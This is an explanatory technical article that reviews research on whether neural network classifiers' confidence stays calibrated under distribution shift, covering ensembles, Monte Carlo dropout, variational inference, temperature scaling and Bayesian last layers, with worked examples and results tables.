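Suppose three networks estimate the chance of pneumonia from a blurred X-ray as 95%, 90% and 10%. Each is confident, but the average is only 65%. If their estimates for a clear X-ray are 95%, 92% and 89%, the average is 92%. Averaging lowers confidence mainly where the networks disagree, so it helps only if they disagree more on inputs they get wrong than on inputs they get right.

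This kind of disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right. More training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a shadow that could equally be pneumonia or oedema. A single network can represent it by splitting its probability between the two diagnoses.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step, so the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally stop using it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep using it, run each input through the network repeatedly with different units switched off, and average the results. Ovadia and colleagues used 300 passes for handwritten digits, 128 for photographs and advertising data, and five for text.

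A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and averaged their outputs. The networks have similar accuracy but different weights because they started from different points.

### Variational inference and last-layer methods

Stochastic variational inference (SVI) replaces the single value of each weight with a probability distribution. Ideally this would be the posterior distribution, which combines a prior belief about the weights $\theta$ with the evidence of the training data $D$:

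$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of realistic size. Variational inference instead searches a simpler family of distributions for a close match $q(\theta)$. In the mean-field version that Ovadia and colleagues used, every weight has its own distribution, independent of the others and described by a mean and a spread. Training adjusts these to maximise

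$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(D \mid \theta)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right).$$

The first term is high when weights drawn from $q$ fit the training data well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as $q$ moves away from the prior, so it penalizes shrinking the spread of $q$ toward zero. The method is stochastic because each training step estimates the total from random draws of weights and a small random batch of data. To classify a new input, the program draws many sets of weights, computes the class probabilities with each set and averages them.

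SVI was hard to apply to larger networks. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues used it in only one layer per block, removed batch normalisation (a standard component), changed the activation function and carefully tuned the starting values. The SVI network therefore differed from the others in more than how it treated uncertainty.

The two last-layer methods apply dropout or SVI only at the final layer. The program computes the features once and repeats only the last step, which takes little extra compute. But all the repeats share the same features, so if an unfamiliar input produces features typical of a known class, the repeats will mostly agree on that class.

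The table compares the costs in the CIFAR-10 experiments, with storage relative to one plain network.

| Method | Networks trained | Passes per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer dropout or SVI | 1 | 1, plus 127 repeats of the last layer | about 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 128 | 1 |
| SVI | 1 | 128 | 2 |
| Ensemble | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ensemble is the most expensive to train and store, although dropout with 128 passes needs more computation for each prediction.

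### Six datasets and their shifts

Ovadia and colleagues used a standard network of the time for each dataset. Some test inputs were altered versions of familiar ones, and others came from classes absent from training.

| Training data | Network | Altered inputs | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet | Rotation by 15° to 180°, or movement by 2 to 14 pixels | Not-MNIST, letters |
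| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-20 | 16 corruptions at 5 strengths | SVHN, house numbers |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | 16 corruptions at 5 strengths | CelebA, faces |
| 20 Newsgroups, ten of its topics | LSTM, a small text network | None | The other ten topics; sentences from LM1B, a different text collection |
| Criteo, advert clicks | Network with three hidden layers | Random replacement of 5% to 95% of categories | None |
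| DNA from ten classes of bacteria | Convolutional network | None | 60 other classes of bacteria |

The evaluation uses 16 types of corruption from Hendrycks and Dietterich, one more than in their main results. Each type is applied at five strengths, which gives 80 corrupted test sets.

The digits are a flawed test at extreme rotations and translations. A 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9, so classifying it as a 9 is hardly a mistake. Translation is cyclic, so pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other, and a shift of 14 pixels can cut a digit in two.

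Ovadia and colleagues call the ten other newsgroup topics "shifted" data, but the network has no output for these topics, so the shift is semantic. The newsgroup results therefore cannot show how confidence behaves when a familiar topic appears in a different style.

The Criteo data contain 37 million records, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the network predicts whether a user will click on an advert. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, Ovadia and colleagues replaced categorical values at random, raising the probability of replacing each value from 5% to 95%. A heavily randomised record keeps the right format but contains much less information, so a good forecast should move towards the overall click rate of about 25%.

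### Corrupted photographs

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruptions became stronger. The table gives medians over the corrupted test sets, plus the 75th percentile for the ECE. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, 75th | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, 75th | ImageNet Brier, median |
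|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
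| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |

The formula in the paper divides the Brier score by the number of classes, but the tables evidently contain the undivided score, because these values are far too large for a divided score, which cannot exceed 0.2 with ten classes. The quartiles of the CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihoods appear to be in reverse order, with the largest value labelled as the 25th percentile, so the ECE and the Brier score are safer guides.

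On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets, the plain network's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points or more. Temperature scaling reduced the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by 61% and the 75th percentile by 38%. On ImageNet, the reductions were 29% and 21%. Temperature scaling removed a smaller share of the error where the error was largest, as one would expect when the temperature is fitted to uncorrupted images.

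The ensemble reduced the ECE by 71% and 62% on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 70% at both points on ImageNet. It also had the highest accuracy on corrupted images and the lowest Brier score on both datasets. It was the best calibrated only under stronger shifts. At the 25th percentile on CIFAR-10, its ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.022 for temperature scaling and 0.021 for dropout. Dropout still had a slightly lower ECE at the median.

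An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, and a reviewer asked whether size alone explained the ensemble's success. Ovadia and colleagues then trained plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters, the pattern detectors that make up each layer. These wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals under medium or strong corruption. They had only about four times as many weights as the originals, so they were still smaller than the full ensemble. But an ensemble of five, with five times as many weights, already had most of the benefit, so size is an unlikely explanation.

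### Better calibration with a worse Brier score

Dropout's results on ImageNet look contradictory. Its median ECE was less than half that of the plain network, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. The two results are compatible because the Brier score has three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on how common each class is, so it is the same for every method on a given test set. Resolution measures how much the average outcome in each group of similar forecasts differs from the overall average, and higher is better. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better.

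In the earlier Mount Sinai example, the uncertainty is $2 \times 0.342 \times 0.658 = 0.45$. The program that gave every patient the same probability has no resolution and no penalty, so its score is also 0.45. The program that separated high-risk from low-risk patients has a resolution of 0.27 and no penalty, so its score is $0.45 - 0.27 = 0.18$.

A method can therefore improve its calibration and still have a worse Brier score if it loses more resolution than it gains in reliability. Dropout did this on ImageNet, where its confidence matched its accuracy more closely but its probabilities distinguished the correct class less well. The dropout network's settings may also have been unsuitable, because ImageNet was the only dataset on which Ovadia and colleagues did not run their automatic search for good settings.

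The ImageNet results also only partly support two statements in the paper. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling, which is true of the ECE but not of the Brier score. They also write that both last-layer methods did worse than the plain network on shifted images. Last-layer SVI mostly did, but last-layer dropout did better than the plain network on ImageNet by both measures, and slightly better on CIFAR-10 by Brier score.

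### Rotated digits

The ranking was different on MNIST. All the methods lost similar amounts of accuracy as the digits were rotated or translated, but their Brier scores diverged. SVI had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. For digits rotated by 60°, it made the fewest high-confidence predictions, and these were correct more often than those of other methods. Temperature scaling did worse here than every method except the plain network.

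Two reviewers asked why SVI performed best on MNIST but not elsewhere. Ovadia and colleagues offered little explanation beyond the difficulty of training it on larger datasets and other types of network. The MNIST tests used a small network with two convolutional layers, where SVI needed none of the changes made for CIFAR-10. Good results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs, and Ovadia and colleagues warn that the MNIST ranking did not carry over to the other datasets.

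### Advert clicks

Criteo is where temperature scaling did harm. The table gives medians over the levels of randomisation and the 75th percentile of the ECE.

| Method | Brier, median | ECE, median | ECE, 75th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.385 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.373 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.366 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.379 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
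| Last-layer SVI | 0.396 | 0.127 | 0.162 |
| SVI | 0.512 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Ovadia and colleagues note in their slides that temperature scaling did better than the plain network on the ordinary test set and worse only under shift. This could happen if the plain network was slightly underconfident on the held-out data. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise confidence, which would help on ordinary test records but add to overconfidence on randomised ones.

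The ensemble had the best AUC and Brier score at most levels of randomisation, but its ECE was slightly worse than the plain network's. Dropout had the best ECE, and above 60% randomisation it also had a better Brier score than the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues traced this to the ensemble's resolution, which fell faster than that of any other method.

None of the methods did well in absolute terms. Always predicting a 25% chance of a click would give a Brier score of about 0.38. The plain network's median score was no better than that, and at the 75th percentile every method scored worse, with dropout the best at 0.393.

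SVI failed completely. Its Brier score was 0.512 and its ECE 0.254 at all three quartiles, so randomising the features made no difference. A network that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would get about the same scores, because it would be wrong on the quarter of records where the user clicked, with a Brier score of nearly 2 for each.

### Inputs from unseen classes

Since the ECE does not apply to unseen classes, Ovadia and colleagues looked at whether the predictions became less certain, using the entropy of the probabilities:

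$$H(x) = -\sum_k \pi_k(x) \ln \pi_k(x).$$

For ten classes, the entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, when all are equally likely. A cautious classifier would have an entropy near the maximum for an input it cannot classify.

Most methods were far too confident on out-of-distribution images. Networks trained on digits usually made high-confidence, low-entropy predictions on images of letters, though SVI was less certain than the rest. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had the highest entropy on house numbers, and the ensemble's was also high. Both last-layer methods did worse than the plain network.

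To detect unseen classes, a user needs entropy to be high on them and lower on familiar images. A temperature above 1 raises the entropy of every prediction, including correct ones, so it may not make the two groups easier to separate. Ovadia and colleagues published histograms of entropy and confidence but no AUROC or FPR95, so it is difficult to tell how many unseen inputs a threshold would have detected.

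In the newsgroup and bacteria tests, the researchers mixed familiar and unseen inputs and measured accuracy on the predictions whose confidence passed a threshold. The plain network classified 95.5% of familiar newsgroup posts correctly. If half of the posts come from unseen topics, its accuracy on the full mixture is about 48%. Accuracy can rise towards 95.5% only if the threshold removes the posts on unseen topics first.

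The ensemble did this best by a clear margin, and was the only method with consistently higher entropy on the ten unseen topics than on the familiar ones. Temperature scaling barely raised the entropy on the unseen topics, and the last-layer methods made more confident mistakes than the plain network, particularly on sentences from LM1B. Still, Ovadia and colleagues concluded in their slides that a threshold on entropy could hardly separate the unseen topics from the familiar ones. The LM1B sentences were easier to separate, since most methods had their highest entropy on them.

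The bacterial sequences were harder still. The classifiers correctly identified about 80% of sequences from the ten known classes. When Ovadia and colleagues added sequences from 60 unseen classes, even the ensemble, again the best method, was badly overconfident: fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct. The exact share depends on how many unseen bacteria are in the mixture, but a laboratory might really encounter such inputs.

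### Conclusions and recommendations

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that uncertainty estimates get worse as shift increases, whatever the method, and that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data. They found deep ensembles to be the most robust overall. Five ensemble members gave most of the gain, though increasing the number to 50 still helped. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with blurred images, so the right number could differ for other shifts. Dropout and SVI also gained less from each extra pass after about five, which suggests that 128 passes are often unnecessary. Extra passes made little difference to the last-layer methods.

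On corrupted photographs, temperature scaling had a lower ECE and a lower Brier score than the plain network at all three quartiles. Two of the study's authors wrote in a January 2020 blog post that it "often made things worse" on shifted data, but the published tables support this only for Criteo. For a developer who can use only one network, temperature scaling was still better than no correction on photographs, provided that nobody assumed the calibration measured on clean images would hold for damaged ones.

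### Limits of the evidence

Almost all the altered inputs were synthetic. Software blurred the photographs, rotated the digits and scrambled the advertising categories. The study did not include natural shifts such as data from a new hospital or a new camera, and the previous section described several gains on artificial corruptions that disappeared on natural shifts. The unseen topics and bacteria are real data, but they test a different ability, which is detecting inputs from classes absent from the training data.

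Ovadia and colleagues released predictions from five independently trained versions of each method for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Criteo, but from only one for ImageNet. The ensemble's lead on ImageNet is probably too large to be due to chance. The differences of about 0.01 in Brier score between the plain network, temperature scaling and last-layer dropout could much more easily be.

The networks were typical of 2019 or smaller, and the text classifier was a one-layer LSTM with 32 units. Every network learned its task from scratch, whereas most classifiers now train first on a large general collection of text or images. The study therefore cannot show whether its ranking applies to pretrained classifiers. Google's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) merged this benchmark with two others and extended it to 19 methods and nine datasets, which made the comparison easier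 to repeat on newer networks.

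## Why do networks stay confident when they are wrong?

Ovadia and colleagues measured how far confidence departs from accuracy when data shift. Several mechanisms can cause this gap, and each fix addresses only some of them.

### Softmax only compares the known classes

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for pneumonia, oedema and healthy give a confidence of 0.67 in pneumonia, and so do logits of −8, −9 and −10. The much lower logits in the second case might indicate that none of the three classes fits the image, but the softmax function discards that information.

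Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying logits of 2, 1 and 0 by five gives 10, 5 and 0, which raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.99. The ranking of the classes stays the same, and there is no new evidence about the image.

Training tends to increase this scale. Standard training minimises the negative log-likelihood, and once a network classifies a training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 always lowers the loss on that image. In the example, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.007. Guo and colleagues use this to explain why larger networks are more overconfident. Larger networks can classify almost every training image correctly, and after that they can reduce the loss further by raising their confidence. When they trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the test error fell from 29% to 27% during a period in which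 the predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by test log-likelihood. They also found higher calibration error in deeper and wider networks and in networks with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, though they do not claim to have proved that these factors cause it.

After training, the network applies the same large weights to every input. If a blurred X-ray has some of the features of pneumonia, the weights can turn them into a large logit, even though those features are less reliable in blurred images. Training without blurred images doesn't penalize the network for being confident and wrong about them.

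### Logit growth far from the training data

A mathematical result for inputs very far from the training data applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what this implies. Take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are only finitely many regions, the scaled input eventually enters one and never leaves it. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

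$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The difference between the logits of two classes is

$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j).$$

This difference grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases, unless $(v_k - v_j)\cdot x$ is zero. One logit therefore outgrows all the others, and the confidence approaches 1.

For example, suppose the logits of two classes are $0.5\alpha + 1$ and $0.3\alpha + 2$. At $\alpha = 1$ the network predicts the second class with 69% confidence. At $\alpha = 10$ it predicts the first class with 73% confidence, and at $\alpha = 50$ with 99.99% confidence. The network can make this last prediction even if no training data support it.

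The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or similar units, but not networks that rescale each input's features to a standard size, as many text models do. It requires that no two classes have the same $v$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit. The result holds for almost every direction.

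The last condition matters most for images. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can brighten a photograph indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem also does not specify how far an input must be from the training data before confidence becomes extreme, so it explains little about a slightly blurred photograph or an X-ray from a new scanner. It is more relevant to unbounded measurements, such as a blood test result that is a thousand times too large because someone entered it in the wrong unit.

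Softmax alone does not make a network confident far from its training data. A radial basis function network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training examples, and each example's contribution shrinks towards zero with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also proved this. For image classifiers, they proposed adding random-noise images to the training and penalising confident predictions on them.

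### Why one temperature cannot follow a shift

Temperature scaling does not prevent this growth. In the two-class example, dividing the logits by $T$ changes their difference from $0.2\alpha - 1$ to $(0.2\alpha - 1)/T$, which still grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases. For inputs closer to the training data, the problem is how the developer chooses $T$.

Minimising the negative log-likelihood on held-out examples leads to the condition

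$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k \pi_{ik}(T)\, z_{ik}.$$

Fitting the temperature $T$ on held-out data makes the sum of the true classes' logits equal to what this sum would be, on average, if the network's probabilities at temperature $T$ were correct. When the network makes more mistakes, the sum of the true classes' logits tends to be smaller, and a higher $T$ makes the two quantities equal again. The chosen temperature therefore reflects how often the network was wrong on the held-out data. After a shift, the sum of the true classes' logits changes, but nobody can compute it without new labels.

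A simple example shows why confidence need not fall on its own. Suppose a network relies on a single measurement $g$ from each X-ray. This measurement is normally distributed with mean 1 in patients with pneumonia and mean −1 in healthy patients, and its variance is 1 in both groups. If the two groups are equally common, Bayes' rule gives $2g$ as the correct logit for pneumonia. Suppose also that the network has learned this rule exactly.

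A noisier scanner then doubles the variance. Each value of $g$ is now weaker evidence, so the correct logit is $g$, but the network still computes $2g$. Its accuracy falls from 84% to 76%, while its average confidence rises from 84% to 86% because the extra noise produces more extreme measurements. A temperature of 2 would restore calibration exactly, but fitting the temperature on held-out images from the old scanner would give 1.

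Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives a relationship of this kind for graph neural networks, which classify items that have links between them, such as papers that cite one another. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the result is

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(t), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \sigma(\kappa t), \qquad T^* = \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

The number $\kappa$ depends on how often linked items belong to the same class and on how noisy their features are. The network is overconfident if $\kappa$ is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1. In the scanner example, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

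Bahi's analysis implies that a single temperature is enough to restore calibration when a shift affects all inputs alike, but choosing it requires knowing the accuracy on the new data. A single temperature chosen with the true labels restored calibration on all five real graphs tested, while temperatures based on estimated accuracy were unreliable. The proofs cover only a simple linear model, so they are only suggestive for deep image networks.

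A shift often affects some inputs more than others. Suppose a network is 90% confident on every image but is right on 90% of those from one scanner and 60% of those from another. With equal numbers from each, the best single temperature lowers the confidence to 75% on every image, which is 15 points too low for the first scanner and 15 points too high for the second. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) reports a similar problem with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. A temperature fitted to the pooled data from all domains did not calibrate the network on individual domains.

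A developer with unlabelled images from a new site can also give more weight to the old labelled examples that resemble the new images and then refit the temperature. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for such reweighting to work under covariate shift. The rule linking inputs to labels must be unchanged, and the old data must include every kind of input that occurs in the new data. An archive of only sharp X-rays fails the second condition if the new scanner produces blurred ones.

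### When averaging networks helps

Training constrains a network's outputs directly only on the training examples. Networks with different random starting weights usually give similar answers on those examples but may give different answers elsewhere. A deep ensemble converts these differences into lower confidence. Suppose five networks each make a prediction with 95% confidence, three for pneumonia and two for healthy. The ensemble's probability of pneumonia is

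$$\frac{3 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 0.05}{5} = 0.59.$$

We can measure the disagreement by comparing the entropy of the average with the average entropy of the members:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar\pi) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(\pi^{(m)}).$$

In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) study this quantity as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The table shows this quantity for three ensembles of five networks.

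| Members' probabilities of pneumonia | Average | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 59% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 50% from all five | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 95% from all five | 95% | 0.20 | 0 |

In the second row, the networks all treat the image as ambiguous, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the third row, they all predict pneumonia, and their average probability is 95% whether or not that prediction is correct.

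An ensemble therefore gives no protection against a mistake that all its members share. In the earlier example of X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a network could score well just by recognising the hospital. Five networks trained on those images could all learn this shortcut. If they receive an X-ray of a healthy patient that looks as though it came from Mount Sinai, all five may predict pneumonia with high confidence.

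Jain and Bates help to explain why this can happen. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in the randomness of training, so their disagreement reflects that randomness and not how much the predictions would change with a different sample of training data. To estimate this second source of variation, Jain and Bates repeatedly reweighted the training examples at random and trained new networks. In their experiments, the randomness of training caused more of the variation, which helps to explain why ensembles work well.

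Random reweighting would not expose the hospital shortcut either, because almost every reweighted dataset would still contain it. Jain and Bates's theory also assumes that some setting of the model's weights gives the true probabilities. It describes how much uncertainty remains about those weights and does not cover features that predict the label in training but later stop doing so.

Ensembles also give only limited protection far from the training data. Each ReLU network approaches full confidence in some class there, according to a theorem by Hein and colleagues. The average confidence of the five networks therefore approaches 100% if they all predict the same class, and 60% if they split three to two between two classes.

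### Bayesian averaging under covariate shift

A full Bayesian average includes every possible setting of the weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. A deep ensemble averages only a few networks, such as five or ten. In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) show that, under idealised assumptions, a deep ensemble is also an exact Bayesian average. Its prior comes from the data and puts all its probability on a few networks that fit the training data as well as possible. The usual prior gives each weight its own normal distribution and spreads the probability much more widely.

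This wide spread can reduce accuracy when data shift. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) examined networks whose weights were sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method takes a lot of computation but approximates the posterior much more closely than dropout or variational inference. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian ResNet-20 was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On the most strongly pixelated images, the Bayesian network was 44% accurate and the conventional one was 69% accurate.

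Their explanation starts with pixels that never vary, such as the corner pixels in the MNIST digits, which are always black and have a value of zero. A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight on such a pixel has no effect on any training prediction. The training data therefore contain no information about that weight, and its posterior distribution is the same as its prior. In each sampled network, that weight is a random draw from the prior.

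These weights have no effect while their pixels stay black. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and 100 of the pixels turn white, with a value of 1. This adds a random number with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ to the input of each first-layer unit, and the number is different in every sampled network.

Conventional training usually penalises large weights. The penalty drives weights that do not help to fit the data towards zero, so the trained network ignores the pixels connected to them. The members of a deep ensemble benefit in the same way. Izmailov and colleagues note that this protection comes mainly from the explicit penalty, because without it the unused weights stay at their random starting values.

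When we average over many sampled neural networks, the random weights may not cancel out, because their effects pass through nonlinear units. The average prediction can therefore differ from that of the single best-fitting model, so the Bayesian average can lose accuracy as well as confidence. In a model that is linear in its weights, the random weights do cancel out, and the two predictions are the same.

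Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same problem arises whenever some linear combination of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, not only when a pixel is always black. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal, their difference is always zero, so the data don't determine the corresponding combination of weights. The same reasoning applies to convolutional networks, with small patches of the image in place of the whole image.

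They tested this by adding noise to MNIST images. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least made the Bayesian average much less accurate but hardly affected the conventional network. Noise along the 50 directions in which they vary most affected both about equally. Bayesian networks also coped better with rotation and shear, which mostly preserve the linear relationships between pixels, than with random noise, which breaks them.

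A different prior reduces the damage. Izmailov and colleagues gave the first-layer weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, so those directions have little effect on the sampled networks' outputs. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many shifts, though they were still worse than a single conventional network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. Sampling takes so much compute that the experiments with this prior used only small networks.

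Despite these results, some approximate Bayesian methods can help under shift. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging generally improved the accuracy and calibration of rodent sleep-stage classifiers on data from new laboratories, genotypes and species. Most of the methods tested started from conventionally trained networks, which may have protected them from random first-layer weights.

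### What a Bayesian last layer can bound

Another option is to leave the trained network as it is and treat only the weights of its last layer as uncertain. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proved that this can limit confidence far from the training data when there are two classes.

Let $\phi$ be the features of an input and $\mu$ the trained last-layer weights, so that the ordinary logit is $\mu \cdot \phi$. The Laplace approximation replaces $\mu$ with a normal distribution centred on it. The covariance $\Sigma$ of this distribution is small in directions where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit to the training data, and large where it would make little difference. Averaging over the distribution gives a confidence of about $\sigma(|z|)$, where

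$$z = \frac{\mu \cdot \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}.$$

The term $\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi$ is the variance of the logit. If the features grow by a factor of $\delta$, the numerator grows by $\delta$, and for large $\delta$ the denominator grows at almost the same rate. The growth cancels, and the confidence far from the data cannot exceed

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

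where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction that the training data determine best.

Weights that the data do not determine are useful in the last layer, although they did harm in the first. The logit is linear in the last-layer weights, so their randomness increases its variance without changing its mean. $z$ always has the same sign as the ordinary logit, so the confidence falls but the predicted class does not change.

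Kristiadi and colleagues compared the method with a plain network and with temperature scaling. They made the far-away inputs by multiplying random-noise images by 100 in the two-class tests and by 2,000 in the ten-class tests. The table gives the average confidence.

| Training data | Test inputs | Plain | Temperature scaling | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | Familiar classes | 96.3% | 90.5% | 76.4% |
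| | Scaled noise | 98.9% | 97.6% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Familiar classes | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| | House numbers | 62.5% | 54.6% | 45.9% |
| | Scaled noise | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% |
| MNIST, ten classes | Familiar classes | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

On the two-class CIFAR-10 task, confidence on scaled noise fell almost to 50%, the lowest possible value. Confidence on familiar classes also fell by about 20 points, which would make the network underconfident if its accuracy was well above 76%. The noise test was also a favourable one, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior partly by looking for low confidence on unscaled noise images.

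The bound can be too high to be useful. If $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$ and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma) = 1$, the confidence far from the data cannot exceed 83%. If $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is 0.01 instead, the bound is above 99.9999%. With more training data, the variance in the best-determined direction usually shrinks, which raises the bound.

Even when the bound is low, confidence settles at some constant instead of falling to $1/K$, an even split between the $K$ classes. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, addresses this by adding a source of uncertainty whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, and confidence falls to $1/K$.

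The original theorem also covers only two classes. The last-layer method worked on scaled noise for ten-class CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it left the average confidence at 99.9%. Treating the weights in all layers as uncertain lowered this to 55.6% but required more computation.

The theorem also gives no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. An X-ray of tuberculosis whose features are typical of pneumonia can still get high confidence, as with the last-layer methods in the 2019 comparison. The training data determine the last-layer weights well for such features, so $\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi$ is small.

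## Which models and repairs keep confidence calibrated under shift today?

Every method that Ovadia and colleagues tested in 2019 lost calibration as the data shifted, but their networks were small and learned each task from scratch. Later image classifiers are larger, often have a different design, and usually train on a large general dataset before learning the task. Several studies since 2021 have measured how well these classifiers' confidence matches their accuracy under shift, with results ranging from encouraging to very poor.

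### Newer architectures

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it. Most older families are convolutional, which means they apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. Two newer families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions. Both were accurate and well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, their ECE rose with the severity of the corruption, but more slowly than in the other families.

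On ordinary photographs, larger networks within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated, the trend Guo and colleagues had reported. Under strong corruption, the larger networks were better calibrated in most families, especially after temperature scaling.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on familiar data is a poor predictor of calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues found the opposite, but they compared architectures, whereas Ovadia and colleagues compared repairs applied to one architecture. Both findings can be true, because a repair fitted to familiar data may fail on shifted data even if some architectures are better calibrated on both.

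The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences between families. When Minderer and colleagues raised the number of pretraining images for one convolutional network from 1.3 million to 300 million, the network's ECE on ImageNet after temperature scaling stayed at about 0.018. They suspected the architecture was responsible for the differences.

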